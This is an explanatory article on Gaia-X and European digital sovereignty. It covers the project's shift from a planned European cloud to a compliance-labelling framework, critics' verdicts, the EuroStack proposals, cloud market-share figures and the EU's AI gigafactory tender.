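# Gaia-X in the debate over European AI sovereignty

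## From a European cloud to a set of rules, 2019 to 2023

Gaia-X is a European project that aims to give companies and governments more control over their data and the computing services they rent. The German and French governments began it in 2019. A non-profit association in Brussels, the Gaia-X European Association for Data and Cloud, took it over after its founding members signed the incorporation papers in September 2020. Many people at first expected Gaia-X to build a European cloud. Within about three years, the association was mostly writing rules, and software to check compliance with them, for organisations that want to share data and buy cloud services from one another.

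### Clouds, hyperscalers and American law

Cloud computing means renting storage and processing power in someone else's data centres and using both over the internet. A hospital that does this buys no servers, pays for what it uses and can add capacity when it needs more. The largest providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers because they have so much capacity that customers can grow quickly without rebuilding anything. Holz's article for Germany's trade and investment agency, *Gaia-X will Europas digitale Souveränität stärken*, put the three companies' combined market share at two thirds. *The Changing Landscape of European Cloud Computing*, a 2021 memo from the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, treated the dominance of non-European providers as both a political and an economic problem.

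American law was part of that political problem. Under the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, US authorities can order an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever it is stored. A US warrant may therefore reach a German firm's files in Frankfurt if Microsoft runs the service. Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, recognises such foreign orders only if an international agreement backs them, so the provider may have to break one law or the other. The EU's Court of Justice added to the unease by finding, in Schrems I and Schrems II, that personal data had weaker protection in the United States than in Europe. The second ruling, in July 2020, also struck down Privacy Shield, the agreement under which companies had been sending data across the Atlantic.

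European politicians said they wanted "digital sovereignty", but they did not all mean the same thing by it. In a text published by PresseBox, the International Data Spaces Association, a German-based group that promotes data sharing between companies, defined it as people and organisations keeping complete control over their data and deciding for themselves who may have access. The ministers who launched Gaia-X also wanted Europe to stop depending on American and Chinese companies. A firm can gain some control over its data without reducing that dependence, for example by setting strict conditions on who may read its files on an Amazon server.

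### The launch and the founders

Germany unveiled the plan, with French backing, on 29 October 2019, Rappler reported. The German economics minister, Peter Altmaier, and his French counterpart, Bruno Le Maire, fully launched it together on 4 June 2020. Altmaier called it "nothing less than a European moonshot in digital policy", according to NDTV. The ministers hoped for at least a prototype by early 2021 but gave no financial details. Le Maire argued that the pandemic had made a secure European cloud more urgent by pushing companies into remote work. Altmaier also invited cloud companies from anywhere in the world to take part if they followed European rules, so the project was open to the hyperscalers from the start.

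Twenty-two organisations signed the papers in Brussels that September, eleven from the German side and eleven from the French. The list that Deutsche Telekom (2020) published is a mixed one:

- **Cloud and network companies:** 3DS Outscale, OVH, Scaleway, PlusServer, German Edge Cloud and the internet exchange DE-CIX.
- **Telecoms operators:** Deutsche Telekom and Orange.
- **Software and IT services:** Atos, SAP, Amadeus and Docaposte.
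- **Industrial companies:** BMW, Bosch, Siemens, Beckhoff Automation, Safran and the power company EDF.
- **Research bodies and associations:** Fraunhofer, the engineering school group IMT, the International Data Spaces Association and CISPE, a trade association of cloud providers.

Officials gave conflicting descriptions of what these organisations were founding. The German Federal Government's *Common digital infrastructure for Europe* introduced Gaia-X as a platform for storing data in external data centres, but also ruled out any product that would compete with existing ones. BMWK, the German economics ministry, said Gaia-X was not meant to compete with hyperscalers and would connect existing services through open interfaces and common standards. Yet Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, promised that September that "we will build a European cloud", based on Gaia-X,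 in a speech quoted in Urgent Communications' *Cloud burst*.

### Rival hopes

Members were no clearer than the politicians about what Gaia-X was meant to be. The French cloud company Scaleway recalled in *Full steam ahead towards a true multi-cloud offering* that in the first months some described it as an "Airbus of the cloud", a European champion that could take on the American giants as Airbus took on Boeing. Others expected the association to run a sovereign cloud itself, and still others talked of a federation or a "metacloud".

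Federation was closest to the technical plan. Each provider would keep its own data centres and describe its services in a common format, and customers could pick from a shared catalogue. A machine builder might store its drawings with OVH, run its simulations at Deutsche Telekom and replace either provider later without starting again. BMWK gave the association the job of writing the common formats, which made it something like a standards body. BMWK also wanted the association to represent its members and speak for them abroad, so those who hoped for a lobby could also cite BMWK's text.

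Commercial interest explains a good deal of the disagreement. Scaleway noticed early that the French side brought three cloud sellers, while the German side leaned towards large industrial companies that mostly bought their cloud services from outside Europe. It named Volkswagen and Deutsche Bank among these companies, though neither was a founding signatory. A car maker that has spent years building on Azure wants its supplier to be more open and easier to leave, while OVH and Scaleway wanted the car maker as a customer. Common rules could serve both, but Scaleway had joined on the understanding that the rules would come with a larger market for European clouds.

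### The American and Chinese members

The involvement of foreign companies in Gaia-X became a public issue at its first summit, in November 2020. Microsoft (2020) wrote a week later that it had been announced as a member at the summit, and Deutsche Telekom reported that the major American and Chinese cloud providers had committed to the project. On 29 March 2021, the board formally accepted all 212 applicant organisations by majority vote, effective 31 March. Gaia-X said in its press release that more than 92 percent of them were based in Europe, which leaves about sixteen from elsewhere. Among these, Holz names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and Palantir from the United States, and Huawei and Alibaba from China.

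The association now had 234 members, and by 9 August 2021 it had 300, according to Gaia-X (2021). Some figures from 2020 are not comparable with these. BMWK's figure of more than 300 organisations that year included everyone helping to develop the project, when the association itself still had only its 22 founders.

People still disagree about whether letting the hyperscalers in was a mistake, but the dispute at the time was largely about how much say they should have. Scaleway had threatened to leave if non-European companies got a role in governing the association, and says it used a veto to prevent this. It accepted that foreign cloud providers had a right to join, but wanted the board to reject companies with a foreign government among their shareholders. It gave Huawei and Palantir as examples, but the board did not adopt the rule.

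Members elected a new board on 7 June 2021, choosing 24 directors from 64 candidates, and Scaleway and Outscale lost their seats. By Scaleway's count, that left OVH as the only cloud company on the board, alongside four telecoms operators and three trade associations (CISPE, Digital Europe and Bitkom) that also had non-European members. Scaleway also complained that the hyperscalers' staff submitted more proposals and comments in the technical committees than smaller firms could answer. There were around 100 meetings a month, and Scaleway had about 400 employees. That summer, 23 smaller companies founded a rival alliance, Euclidia, for European firms only.

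On 18 November 2021, as the second summit opened, Scaleway announced that it would not renew its membership. Its chief executive, Yann Lechelle, told Computer Weekly and others that a "polarisation paradox" was slowing the association down and protecting the existing market. Scaleway had a commercial interest in this explanation, which also advertised its own multi-cloud products. Lechelle had earlier found it "very satisfying to see the association up and running" in Scaleway's *GAIA-X evolutions*, a response to the vote on the 212 applicants. Scaleway's point about the trade associations also appears in ITPro's *Gaia-X*, a critical article from 2022, which observed that CISPE and Bitkom represented Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as European firms.

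### From infrastructure to rules

Others stayed in Gaia-X, including Sovereign Cloud Stack, an open-source project for building compatible clouds. *We continue to work on Gaia-X for more digital sovereignty* (Urban, Kronlage-Dammers and colleagues, 2021), written on the project's behalf, describes a summit concerned with "rule-based federated data ecosystems". These are groups of organisations that exchange data under agreed conditions, which is some way from a joint cloud.

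The work of building infrastructure moved to a separate project, Structura-X. At the same summit, Altmaier called for companies to build Gaia-X-compatible infrastructure alongside the industry projects, and seven providers, including Atos and Deutsche Telekom, agreed to try. According to Deutsche Telekom's *Lighthouse project for European cloud infrastructure*, Structura-X had 28 members from ten countries by February 2022. They expected their first certified services by the middle of that year, while the association had promised the first labelled services for December 2021.

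Public funding shows the same split. The German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, announced on 28 February 2022 that eleven projects with 114 partners would receive about €117.4 million up to the end of 2024 (*Gaia-X funding competition*, 2022). The competition was for examples of how organisations could use Gaia-X, and the sixteen outlines that had won its first round in June 2021 included ideas for health care, construction and education. For France, BMWK could point in 2020 only to existing data-sharing and AI programmes, with a budget of €30 million, that might support Gaia-X projects.

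The larger sums for infrastructure went through a separate scheme, IPCEI-CIS, under which EU governments may subsidise a common cloud project once the Commission approves the aid. Holz put Germany's planned contribution at €750 million. SPD-Fraktion's *450 Millionen Euro für EU-Cloud* (2023) announced in December 2023 that the government was releasing €450 million. Holz expected the scheme to build on Gaia-X standards, but its money should not be counted as Gaia-X funding.

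BMWK had always wanted the association to write specifications, and to run central services only where its members could not. Gaia-X's aim had narrowed modestly from that plan, but greatly from von der Leyen's European cloud. Even the federation had shrunk, since the association no longer set out to make different providers' machines work together. Christoph Strnadl, its chief technology officer, told InfoQ (2026) that Gaia-X is neither a cloud platform nor a common interface between clouds. It gives organisations a way to establish who they are dealing with and whether a service meets the rules.

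### How a service gets its label

The association calls this the Trust Framework. Its rulebook, the Compliance Document of Gaia-X (2024), reached release 3.0.0 in May 2026, and the details here follow that release. For example, a company in Lyon might store X-ray images for clinics and want a label for the service.

The company first identifies itself by filling in a machine-readable form with its legal details, accepting the association's terms and signing the result with a cryptographic key that a recognised authority has tied to its name. The signed statement is a "verifiable credential", which means anyone can check by computer who issued it and whether somebody has altered it.

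Next the company describes the storage service in the same way, using Gaia-X's fixed vocabulary, which lets software compare offers. The description answers questions such as which country's law governs the contract and how a clinic gets its images back if it leaves. For some answers, the company attaches a link to a document and a digital fingerprint that will no longer match if the text changes. For others, it may need a certificate from an outside auditor, for example under SecNumCloud, the French government's security standard for cloud services.

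The company then sends everything to a clearing house. Approved firms run the official clearing houses, and Gaia-X sets the rules but operates none of them. The first four operators were Aruba in Italy, T-Systems in Germany, and Aire Networks and Arsys in Spain. Gaia-X requires them to do the basic checks for free. The clearing house's software checks the signature, looks for missing information and confirms that any auditor has the right to certify the point in question. If the checks pass, it issues its own signed credential, which is the proof of compliance or the label. The credential covers only the storage service. A service that runs on another company's cloud cannot get a higher grade than that cloud.

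There are four grades, a basic one and three labels.

| Grade | Checking | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Compliance | Signed declaration, automated checks | Basic terms on contracts, security and switching |
| Label Level 1 | As above | Data protection under EU law; customer can choose a contract under European law |
| Label Level 2 | Outside audit, mainly of security | Customer can choose to keep all data in the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway |
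| Label Level 3 | Outside audit, extended to switching and European control | All customer data stays in the EEA; headquarters there; no foreign control; no access to data for foreign subcontractors; ability to keep the service going independently |

If an American fund bought a majority of the Lyon company, the service would lose Level 3 but could keep Level 2 without changing its staff or servers.

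Declarations receive little checking. Gaia-X's *Criteria assessment methods* states that a declaration passes if the required information is present, and that clearing houses do not verify the content of linked documents. If the Lyon company links to a contract that lacks the promised clause, the software will not detect the omission. The association can mark the company's key as untrusted, but only after it learns of the false statement.

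Even at Level 3, the top grade, a provider may make a declaration instead of undergoing an outside audit for any requirement with fewer than two recognised standards in the rulebook. The rulebook lists only one standard, SecNumCloud, for the location of the headquarters and none for control by foreign shareholders, so the provider's own declaration is currently enough for both.

The lower grades also do not protect customers from the CLOUD Act. A hyperscaler can meet the Level 2 location rule by offering storage in Frankfurt, but a US warrant can still reach data stored there. Level 3 addresses this by excluding American-controlled providers. A European provider that does business in the United States might still receive an American order, and the rules require it to resist unless the order is valid under EU law. An American court may disregard that requirement.

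Finally, two labelled services will not necessarily work together. A provider has to explain how customers can export their data and in what formats, but moving a running application from OVH to T-Systems still requires engineering work.

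## Verdicts of failure and the EuroStack alternative, 2024 to 2025

Francesco Bonfiglio was chief executive of the Gaia-X association until 2023. In October 2024 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, published an interview in which he explained what he thought had gone wrong. Other critics were harsher, and some wanted to scrap Gaia-X. Bonfiglio later contributed to a larger plan called EuroStack, which aims to build up European suppliers at every layer of digital technology, from chips to AI.

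### Bonfiglio's diagnosis

Like Scaleway, Bonfiglio said members had never agreed on what Gaia-X was for. His own strategy was to join Europe's many small providers into one trusted network. No single European company could match a hyperscaler's range of services, but he thought a federation could. He also thought most customers did not need a hyperscaler's almost unlimited capacity.

The association never built that network. Bonfiglio said that lobbyists inside and outside the association removed or weakened requirements, and that it lost sight of its main goal. This part of his account is hard to check because he gave no example of a weakened requirement and was in charge for much of the time.

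He said the Commission believed in Gaia-X but never defined digital sovereignty and could not make a private association's rules compulsory. In his view, politicians had dictated the methods of cloud policy generally, when they should have decided what Europe needed and left the methods to industry. He also objected to EU competition law, under which the results of publicly funded work must be open to everyone, including American companies.

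If he were starting again, Bonfiglio would create two bodies. A think tank would write the standard, with working groups that had to deliver releases on a schedule. A separate company would develop and sell services, funded at first by members' fees and later by private and public investors. Gaia-X only ever had something like the think tank. A company selling services would have quickly found out whether anyone wanted them, but it would also have competed with members such as OVH, and the German government had ruled out competing products at the start.

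### The argument over open membership

Bonfiglio still defended the decision to admit Amazon, Microsoft and others. He said that competition rules required it and that Europe could win only by offering something new, "beating, not excluding, competition". He blamed the association for giving in to lobbying after the companies joined.

Frank Karlitschek thinks letting the hyperscalers in was the mistake. He runs Nextcloud, a German company whose file-sharing software competes with Microsoft's. *Chronicle of a Failure Foretold* (2025), a blog post by the open-source advocate Stefane Fermigier, quotes him calling Gaia-X a "paper monster" that the hyperscalers had hijacked by flooding it with documents. Karlitschek dates the decline to the founding of the association in Belgium, when politicians withdrew and left an industry consortium "without a mission". Bonfiglio complained of too much political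 direction, but he was talking about European cloud policy as a whole, so the two men may disagree less than it seems.

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who became a leading voice of the EuroStack campaign, wrote in *European Digital Sovereignty is an Industrial Project* (2025) that the Commission "poisoned the well" by giving in to the hyperscalers' pleas for inclusion. This does not fit the record very well, since Germany's economics minister had invited foreign companies at the launch in June 2020 and the association's board voted them in.

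The best evidence against open membership is still Scaleway's complaint that the hyperscalers' staff submitted more proposals than small firms could answer. The complaint is first-hand, though from a competitor, and it is clearer evidence of delay than of sabotage. Excluding the Americans would also have had a drawback, because many of the industrial members already ran their systems on American clouds, and rules that their main supplier could not adopt would have been of little use to them.

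### Documents or products

Other critics focused less on who took part in Gaia-X than on what it produced. Bert Hubert's *Gaia-X is a distraction which should be abandoned* is the most detailed attack of this kind. Hubert, a Dutch software developer, searched the Gaia-X specifications for definitions of the services cloud customers rent, such as file storage, virtual machines and databases, and found none. A customer switching providers needs both of them to offer, for example, storage that responds to the same commands. Gaia-X had instead standardised how a provider describes its compliance with standards, which Hubert considered two steps removed from being useful.

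He thought this did harm, because politicians kept telling him that Europe already had its answer to Amazon and then ignored better ideas. He had also heard that the cost might exceed €200 million, but could not confirm it.

*Gaia-X And The Sovereign Cloud*, by the American market-research firm Forrester, also reports that no production-ready services had reached customers. It credits Gaia-X with drawing attention to data sovereignty, which prompted the hyperscalers to speed up plans they already had. Gaia-X's founders probably did not want to influence the hyperscalers in this way.

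In a reply that Hubert published, Gaia-X denied that the project was ever supposed to build an EU cloud and quoted its original 2021 mission to show that the target had not changed. The quotation only partly supports its case. It promises standards and tools for sharing data, but it also describes Gaia-X as a federation of cloud infrastructure, which critics say is missing.

Ulrich Ahle, Bonfiglio's successor, has mostly responded by promising to deliver. Computer Weekly's *EU promotes plan to usurp US Big Tech with digital market* reported him saying at the association's November 2024 summit in Helsinki that the designs were complete and now had to be put into use. He thought Europe had lost the consumer market to the hyperscalers but still had a good chance in business-to-business services. Ernst Stöckl-Pukall, head of digital policy at the German economics ministry, told the summit that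 copying the hyperscalers would be impossible because it would cost too much.

A year later, at the November 2025 summit in Porto, Ahle reported that Europe had more than 150 Gaia-X projects in preparation but "just a handful" in operation that brought benefits to users, according to ITPro's *CIOs wrestle with Europe's new digital sovereignty approach*. He also announced a catalogue of 600 services from 15 providers, which he wanted to expand to 1,000 services by the end of the year. The catalogue partly addresses the complaint that there was nothing to buy, but not Hubert's objection, since two services in it may still be incompatible.

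Ahle told the summit that American providers could fully serve about 90 percent of the market, Channel Dive reported. He said the other 10 percent, which includes defence and critical infrastructure, needed providers headquartered in Europe because of the CLOUD Act. Catherine Jestin, who chairs the Gaia-X board and heads digital technology at Airbus, said that Airbus uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not for its most critical applications.

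Ahle's 90 percent is a rough estimate, but it shows how far the association had moved from the hopes of 2020. European providers already hold about 15 percent of their home market. If only a tenth of that market needs a European provider, the main task is to move the right customers, and an "Airbus of the cloud" looks unnecessary. Bonfiglio and the EuroStack campaigners want much more than a shift of customers.

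### What the market shares show

Much of the case against Gaia-X rests on the falling market share of European cloud companies. Bonfiglio told the AI Now Institute that their share fell from 26 percent in 2017 to 10 percent in 2020. This is poor evidence against Gaia-X, because nearly all of the decline came before the association, founded in September 2020, had done any work.

The 10 percent figure also looks like a mistake, with a fall of ten points reported as a fall to 10 percent. Most such figures come from Synergy Research Group, an American firm that tracks cloud revenues. Its *European Cloud Providers Struggle to Reverse Market Share Losses* (2021) reports that the share fell from 26 percent to just under 16 percent by the third quarter of 2020. Fermigier, citing Bonfiglio, wrote that the share had fallen by three quarters in three years, but even Bonfiglio's numbers give a fall of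 about three fifths.

Synergy's later figures appear in two more of its releases, *European Cloud Providers Continue to Grow but Still Lose Market Share* (2022) and *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), and in Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share*.

| Latest period covered | European share in 2017 | Latest European share |
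|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2020 | 26% | Under 16% |
| Second quarter of 2021 | 27% | Well under 16% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | 27% | 13% |
| Full year 2024 | 29% | About 15%, little changed since 2022 |

The starting figure has risen from 26 to 29 percent, so Synergy has evidently revised its estimates. A difference of a point or two between releases therefore means little.

A study for the European Parliament (2025) gives 13 percent for 2025, which would mean that the decline had resumed, but its footnote cites a LinkedIn article. A summary of the same study, *European Software and Cyber Dependencies* (Gineikyte-Kanclere, Eggert and Skiotyte, 2025), gives 13 percent for 2022 and cites Synergy's release of that year, so the figure given for 2025 is almost certainly from 2022.

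Most of the decline in European providers' market share came before Gaia-X began, with perhaps a little more in its first two years and roughly none since. Their sales grew throughout. Synergy puts the 2024 market at €61 billion, six times its size in 2017, so European providers' sales rose from roughly €3 billion to about €9 billion.

Gaia-X probably deserves little credit for the levelling off. John Dinsdale, a chief analyst at Synergy, says that European providers have mostly settled into serving local customers with particular needs, sometimes as partners of the American companies. In January 2021, when Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had 67 very large data centres in Europe, he compared Gaia-X to King Canute trying to stop the tide. Open Markets Institute's *Testimony before the European Parliament's Internal Market Committee* blames the loss of share on anti-competitive practices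 such as bundling cloud services with software that customers already depend on. If that is right, a labelling scheme could not have done much about it. The figures do support the narrower charge that Gaia-X won back none of the lost market share.

### EuroStack: the report

A "stack" is a set of technologies in layers, each depending on the ones below it. A hospital's AI tool runs on software, which runs in a cloud, which depends on networks and chips, and the chips need refined metals. Europe could own the cloud and still be cut off from the chips. Gaia-X had dealt mainly with cloud and data, while EuroStack proposes treating all the layers as one problem.

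EuroStack gained momentum at a conference in the European Parliament on 24 September 2024, which Caffarra and Francesca Bria, an innovation scholar, helped to organise. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had just published his report on European competitiveness. According to Bonfiglio, some readers took the report as a surrender to American technology and others as a call for radical action. He highlighted its cloud chapter's support for federations of providers and its call for fewer regulatory barriers to collaboration, including between European and American companies. He worried that governments would go on spending money in the same fragmented way.

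Bria sketched a plan the next month in *European Digital Independence*, an essay in the same AI Now Institute collection as Bonfiglio's interview. Bria, Timmers and Gernone (2025) published the full version in February 2025 as *EuroStack*, a report for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. It covers each of the layers: raw materials and energy, chips, networks, connected devices, cloud, software, and data and AI. They note that Europe uses about 20 percent of the world's microchips and makes 9 percent, and that American developers have built 70 percent of the foundational AI models since 2017.

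The EuroStack report calls for €300 billion of investment over ten years. The first €10 billion would go into a European Sovereign Tech Fund to pay for working demonstrations chosen through open competition. Public bodies would buy European by default on a "comply or explain" basis, and any exception would need an objective assessment of the risk to Europe's autonomy. The Bertelsmann Stiftung suggests that a Buy European Act could put this into law. The report rejects complete self-sufficiency as neither feasible nor desirable.

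Bria and her co-authors want a federated governance model, in which regions keep some autonomy but governments, companies and investors commit to common long-term goals. In her essay, Bria also proposes a task force drawn from national innovation agencies, growing technology firms and industry leaders, under an independent governance framework. This is less concrete than Bonfiglio's proposal for a think tank and an operating company.

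The report attributes Gaia-X's troubles to competing national agendas, red tape, a failure to scale and the lack of a common vision. It does not list American membership among the causes. Bria and her co-authors conclude that Europe needs more coordination and far more money, and they keep the federated approach.

### EuroStack: the industry campaign

The campaign overlaps with the report but puts customers first. Bonfiglio contributed to both, and Caffarra helped review the report. The campaign's founding text, *#EuroStack* by Berjon, Caffarra and colleagues (2025), is a pitch paper published that January with the slogan "demo not memo". They argue that earlier European schemes had no market impact because nobody required the participants to produce anything they could sell. They therefore want every funded project to have to meet business targets, which is another form of Bonfiglio's operating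 company.

The pitch paper overstates some of its case. It dismisses IPCEI-CIS, the subsidy programme for cloud infrastructure, among other schemes, although Germany had begun to fund it only a year earlier. The paper also warns that European cloud companies could be extinct within three to five years if their decline since 2017 continued at the same pace, but Synergy's figures show that the decline had levelled off in 2022.

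The plan also has more in common with Gaia-X than the slogan suggests. Berjon and colleagues propose to pool the best existing European services through platforms that automatically check who the participants are and whether their services can be trusted. The Gaia-X clearing houses run much the same checks.

On 14 March 2025 the campaign sent its demands to von der Leyen in an open letter, EuroStack's *European Industry Calls for Strong Commitment to Sovereign Digital Infrastructure* (2025). Airbus, Dassault Systèmes and more than 90 smaller companies and lobby groups signed it, according to Reuters' *Airbus and others call for sovereign infrastructure fund, buy European* (2025). They asked for:

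- a formal requirement for the public sector to "Buy European", and incentives for private companies to do so;
- support for pooling existing European services under common standards;
- a Sovereign Infrastructure Fund, mainly for expensive areas such as chips and quantum computing;
- a voluntary certificate for cloud services that foreign law cannot reach.

They wanted stricter criteria in EUCS, the EU's planned security certification for cloud services. The Commission had earlier asked for such a clause at the highest level. It would require European headquarters and majority European ownership, according to the EU's security-studies institute (EUISS, 2025). The Gaia-X Level 3 label has similar conditions, but a label from a private association carries less weight with buyers than an official certificate would.

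The signatories named no sum for their fund. By mid-2025, Caffarra was attacking think tanks that wanted Brussels to fund everything with "hundreds of billions". She accepts public money for specific gaps, but argues that companies will invest once they have orders. European public bodies spend an estimated €70 billion a year on IT, and she suggests reserving perhaps 30 percent of it, about €21 billion, for European suppliers. That is more than twice what European providers earned from cloud services in Europe in 2024, although the €70 billion covers much more than cloud.

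### Cost, trade rules and feasibility

ECIPE, a free-trade think tank in Brussels, objects that public bodies would get fragmented and expensive services instead of the best and cheapest ones. It expects American companies to adapt to European demands, as they did with "sovereign cloud" products, and accuses EuroStack of itself relying on American technology.

Whether European services cost more depends on the layer. Hubert, a critic of Gaia-X, points out that companies such as Hetzner and OVH rent out servers for much less than the hyperscalers. The same is not true of ready-made databases, AI tools and office software, where Caffarra admits that there are gaps in the European offering and that customers would need help with the cost of switching. The sovereign cloud products do not remove the legal problem, as Ahle and Jestin said in Porto.

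The campaign answers the charge of protectionism by saying that it wants only a portion of demand and would leave the rest open. Caffarra calls the idea that this breaks World Trade Organization rules a "red herring", and says American trade experts have confirmed that the United States would not sue. But that is a prediction about American behaviour, and a rule can breach a treaty even if nobody sues. EuroStack (2026) later argued that Europe should not interpret trade rules restrictively, which seems to concede that they can be read that way.

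Feasibility is the harder objection. Dinsdale calls the American lead "an impossible hill to climb". Synergy estimates that American cloud providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, or €40 billion a year. Bria and her co-authors' €300 billion comes to €30 billion a year, and it has to cover chips, networks and software as well as cloud.

Caffarra largely accepts this. She writes that European companies could not replicate the hyperscalers even if they tried, and that survival is the more realistic goal. EuroStack's *Organizing "Demand Pull", Not Just "Supply Push"* (2026) dismisses "Where are Europe's hyperscalers?" as the wrong question and proposes alliances of buyers instead. It argues that suppliers will not invest without orders, and no customer wants to move first. The proposal is plausible for basic storage and computing, where European services already exist, but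 less convincing for the services that are missing, because a hospital cannot wait five years for a product it orders.

Politicians have taken up parts of both programmes. The European Parliament's *MEPs' proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* reports that in June 2025 its industry committee backed a European digital public infrastructure running from semiconductors to AI. When the Parliament later called for less dependence on American companies, the Greens wanted products made in the EU to be the rule in public purchasing, heise online's *Digital liberation* reported. The Commission responded to the demand for European buying with the Cloud and AI Development Act of June 2026. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reports that the act's impact assessment sets a target of 30 percent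 of the market for European providers by 2035. They held roughly that share in 2017.

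## Computing power: InvestAI, the gigafactories and the cloud law, 2025 to 2026

A rule that favours European suppliers can steer orders for storage and ordinary computing to companies such as OVH and Hetzner, which already sell them. But training a large AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together, and few sites in Europe can offer that. The European Commission wants private companies to build several such sites, which it calls AI gigafactories, with the EU and national governments as early customers. It announced the plan in February 2025, and bidding opened in July 2026.

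### Why training needs concentrated hardware

A large AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers. At each step of training, thousands of chips each process a different batch of text and calculate how those numbers should change. They have to combine their results before the next step can begin, and a long run has tens or hundreds of thousands of steps.

If a model has 100 billion parameters of two bytes each, one full set of changes comes to 200 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit link of the kind used inside AI data centres can carry that in four seconds, while a 10-gigabit link between two companies would need 160 seconds. Over 100,000 training steps, transfers would take less than five days on the fast link and about six months on the slow one. Engineers can reduce the gap by compressing the data or exchanging it less often, and some companies train across several sites joined by dedicated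 fibre. But a catalogue of small providers, each with a few hundred chips and an ordinary connection, is poorly suited to training a large model.

AI work other than training the largest models is easier to spread across data centres. Once a model is finished, each user's request can go to a different data centre, and adapting an existing model to a particular task often takes only a few machines. The federated cloud that Gaia-X's founders imagined might therefore have handled a good deal of everyday AI use, but it would not have given Europe a way to train rivals to the largest American models.

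### InvestAI and the original plan

Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. *The AI Gigafactory* (Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou, 2026) describes the original scheme as five sites for training "AI frontier models", meaning very large general-purpose ones. *From ambition to action*, by the consultancy Analysys Mason, refers to a vision of "gigawatt-scale campuses".

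An informal call for AI gigafactories in 2025 drew 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. The proposals were not binding, and the formal call was then delayed several times. The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* reported that by June 2026 the number of interested companies had fallen from 70 to about 10, and at least two consortia were reconsidering. The EU had enough money for only two of the five sites before 2028. The Commission eventually chose to support more sites, with a small first payment for each.

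### The tender of July 2026

The legal basis is Regulation 2026/150, which the EU adopted in January 2026. It allowed public bodies either to pay part of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment or to promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, opened bidding on 30 July for up to seven sites. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the digital-policy think tank Open Future, explains that the tender relies on promises to buy computing time.

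EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divides them into two sizes:

| | Medium-scale (Lot 1) | Large-scale (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites sought | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| Firm EU money per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible further EU money per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

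The chip numbers are in "H100 equivalents", a unit based on an Nvidia chip that came out in 2022. The scoring favours bidders who install the newest hardware. If a newer chip did the work of four H100s, a large-scale site could reach its full size with 25,000 of the newer chips.

After its expansion, a gigafactory must have three to four times as many advanced chips as the strongest of Europe's existing AI factories, the smaller centres attached to its supercomputers. Press reports often omit that the rule applies only after expansion. The benchmark is JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 H100 equivalents, and a medium-scale gigafactory could open with hardly more computing power than JUPITER has now. Together, the seven sites must have at least 220,000 H100 equivalents at opening, while Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou put a single American installation, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, at 200,000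 chips. Even after expansion, the minimum power requirement is about a seventh of a gigawatt.

Winning consortia would have up to 18 months to open their sites. The public buyers would then pay for computing time over five years at agreed prices. Bids must also include a binding roadmap for the expansion, although the EU's funding for that stage is only an estimate. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for selecting the winners, so the first sites might open in the second half of 2028.

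Governments would buy more than raw computing power. At a medium-scale site, half of the computing time they initially buy would go to managed platforms where researchers and developers can build models. The other half would go to ready-made services, such as hosted models and translation, mainly for public administrations and small companies. A gigafactory must still be able to train very large models, but the tender gives everyday uses a much larger role than the 2025 plan did.

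### What the public money covers

EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. If a site costs €4.5 billion, including €3 billion for computing equipment, the EU may buy computing time worth up to €510 million, or 17 percent of the equipment cost. National governments have to contribute at least as much as the EU. If they match the EU's maximum exactly, public support totals €1.02 billion, or 34 percent of the equipment cost and 23 percent of the cost of the whole site.

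Only a large-scale site could receive €510 million from the EU, because EU support for a medium-scale one stops at €500 million. Only €200 million of that €510 million would be a firm commitment. With the same amount from national governments, guaranteed orders would total €400 million, about 9 percent of the site's cost.

Under the purchasing model, the consortium would also have to raise the entire €4.5 billion itself, since the public buyers pay nothing until the site is running. A government contract may, however, persuade a bank to lend. Before the tender came out, Papaevangelou and Vogiatzoglou expected public money to cover about a third of construction.

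The EU has committed €1 billion for all seven sites together. Another €4 billion depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments are still negotiating. If the EU spent all €5 billion and national governments matched it, public orders would reach €10 billion. Expected private investment of €20 billion or more makes up the rest of the €30 billion in the headline *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026).

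### Who would rent the rest?

Octave Klaba, the chief executive of OVHcloud, thinks the public orders are far too small. He told Reuters that a gigafactory would need annual sales of €300 million to €400 million to break even, while public bodies would buy only €40 million of computing a year (Marchandon, 2026, *OVHcloud CEO says public commitment for EU AI gigafactories too small*). The €40 million figure fits a medium-scale site, where committed EU and national money totals €200 million over five years. A large-scale site would get €80 million a year, but its break-even point would probably be higher too. Klaba estimates that an operator would have to spend at least €600 million on chips that lose value quickly.

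Klaba is not neutral, since OVHcloud would benefit from larger public orders, but the tender confirms his figure for those orders. He also said that the focus on national markets had kept his company out of the existing French consortia, because no single country has enough customers. The tender allows cross-border projects, but each government has a reason to want a site in its own country because it contributes matching money.

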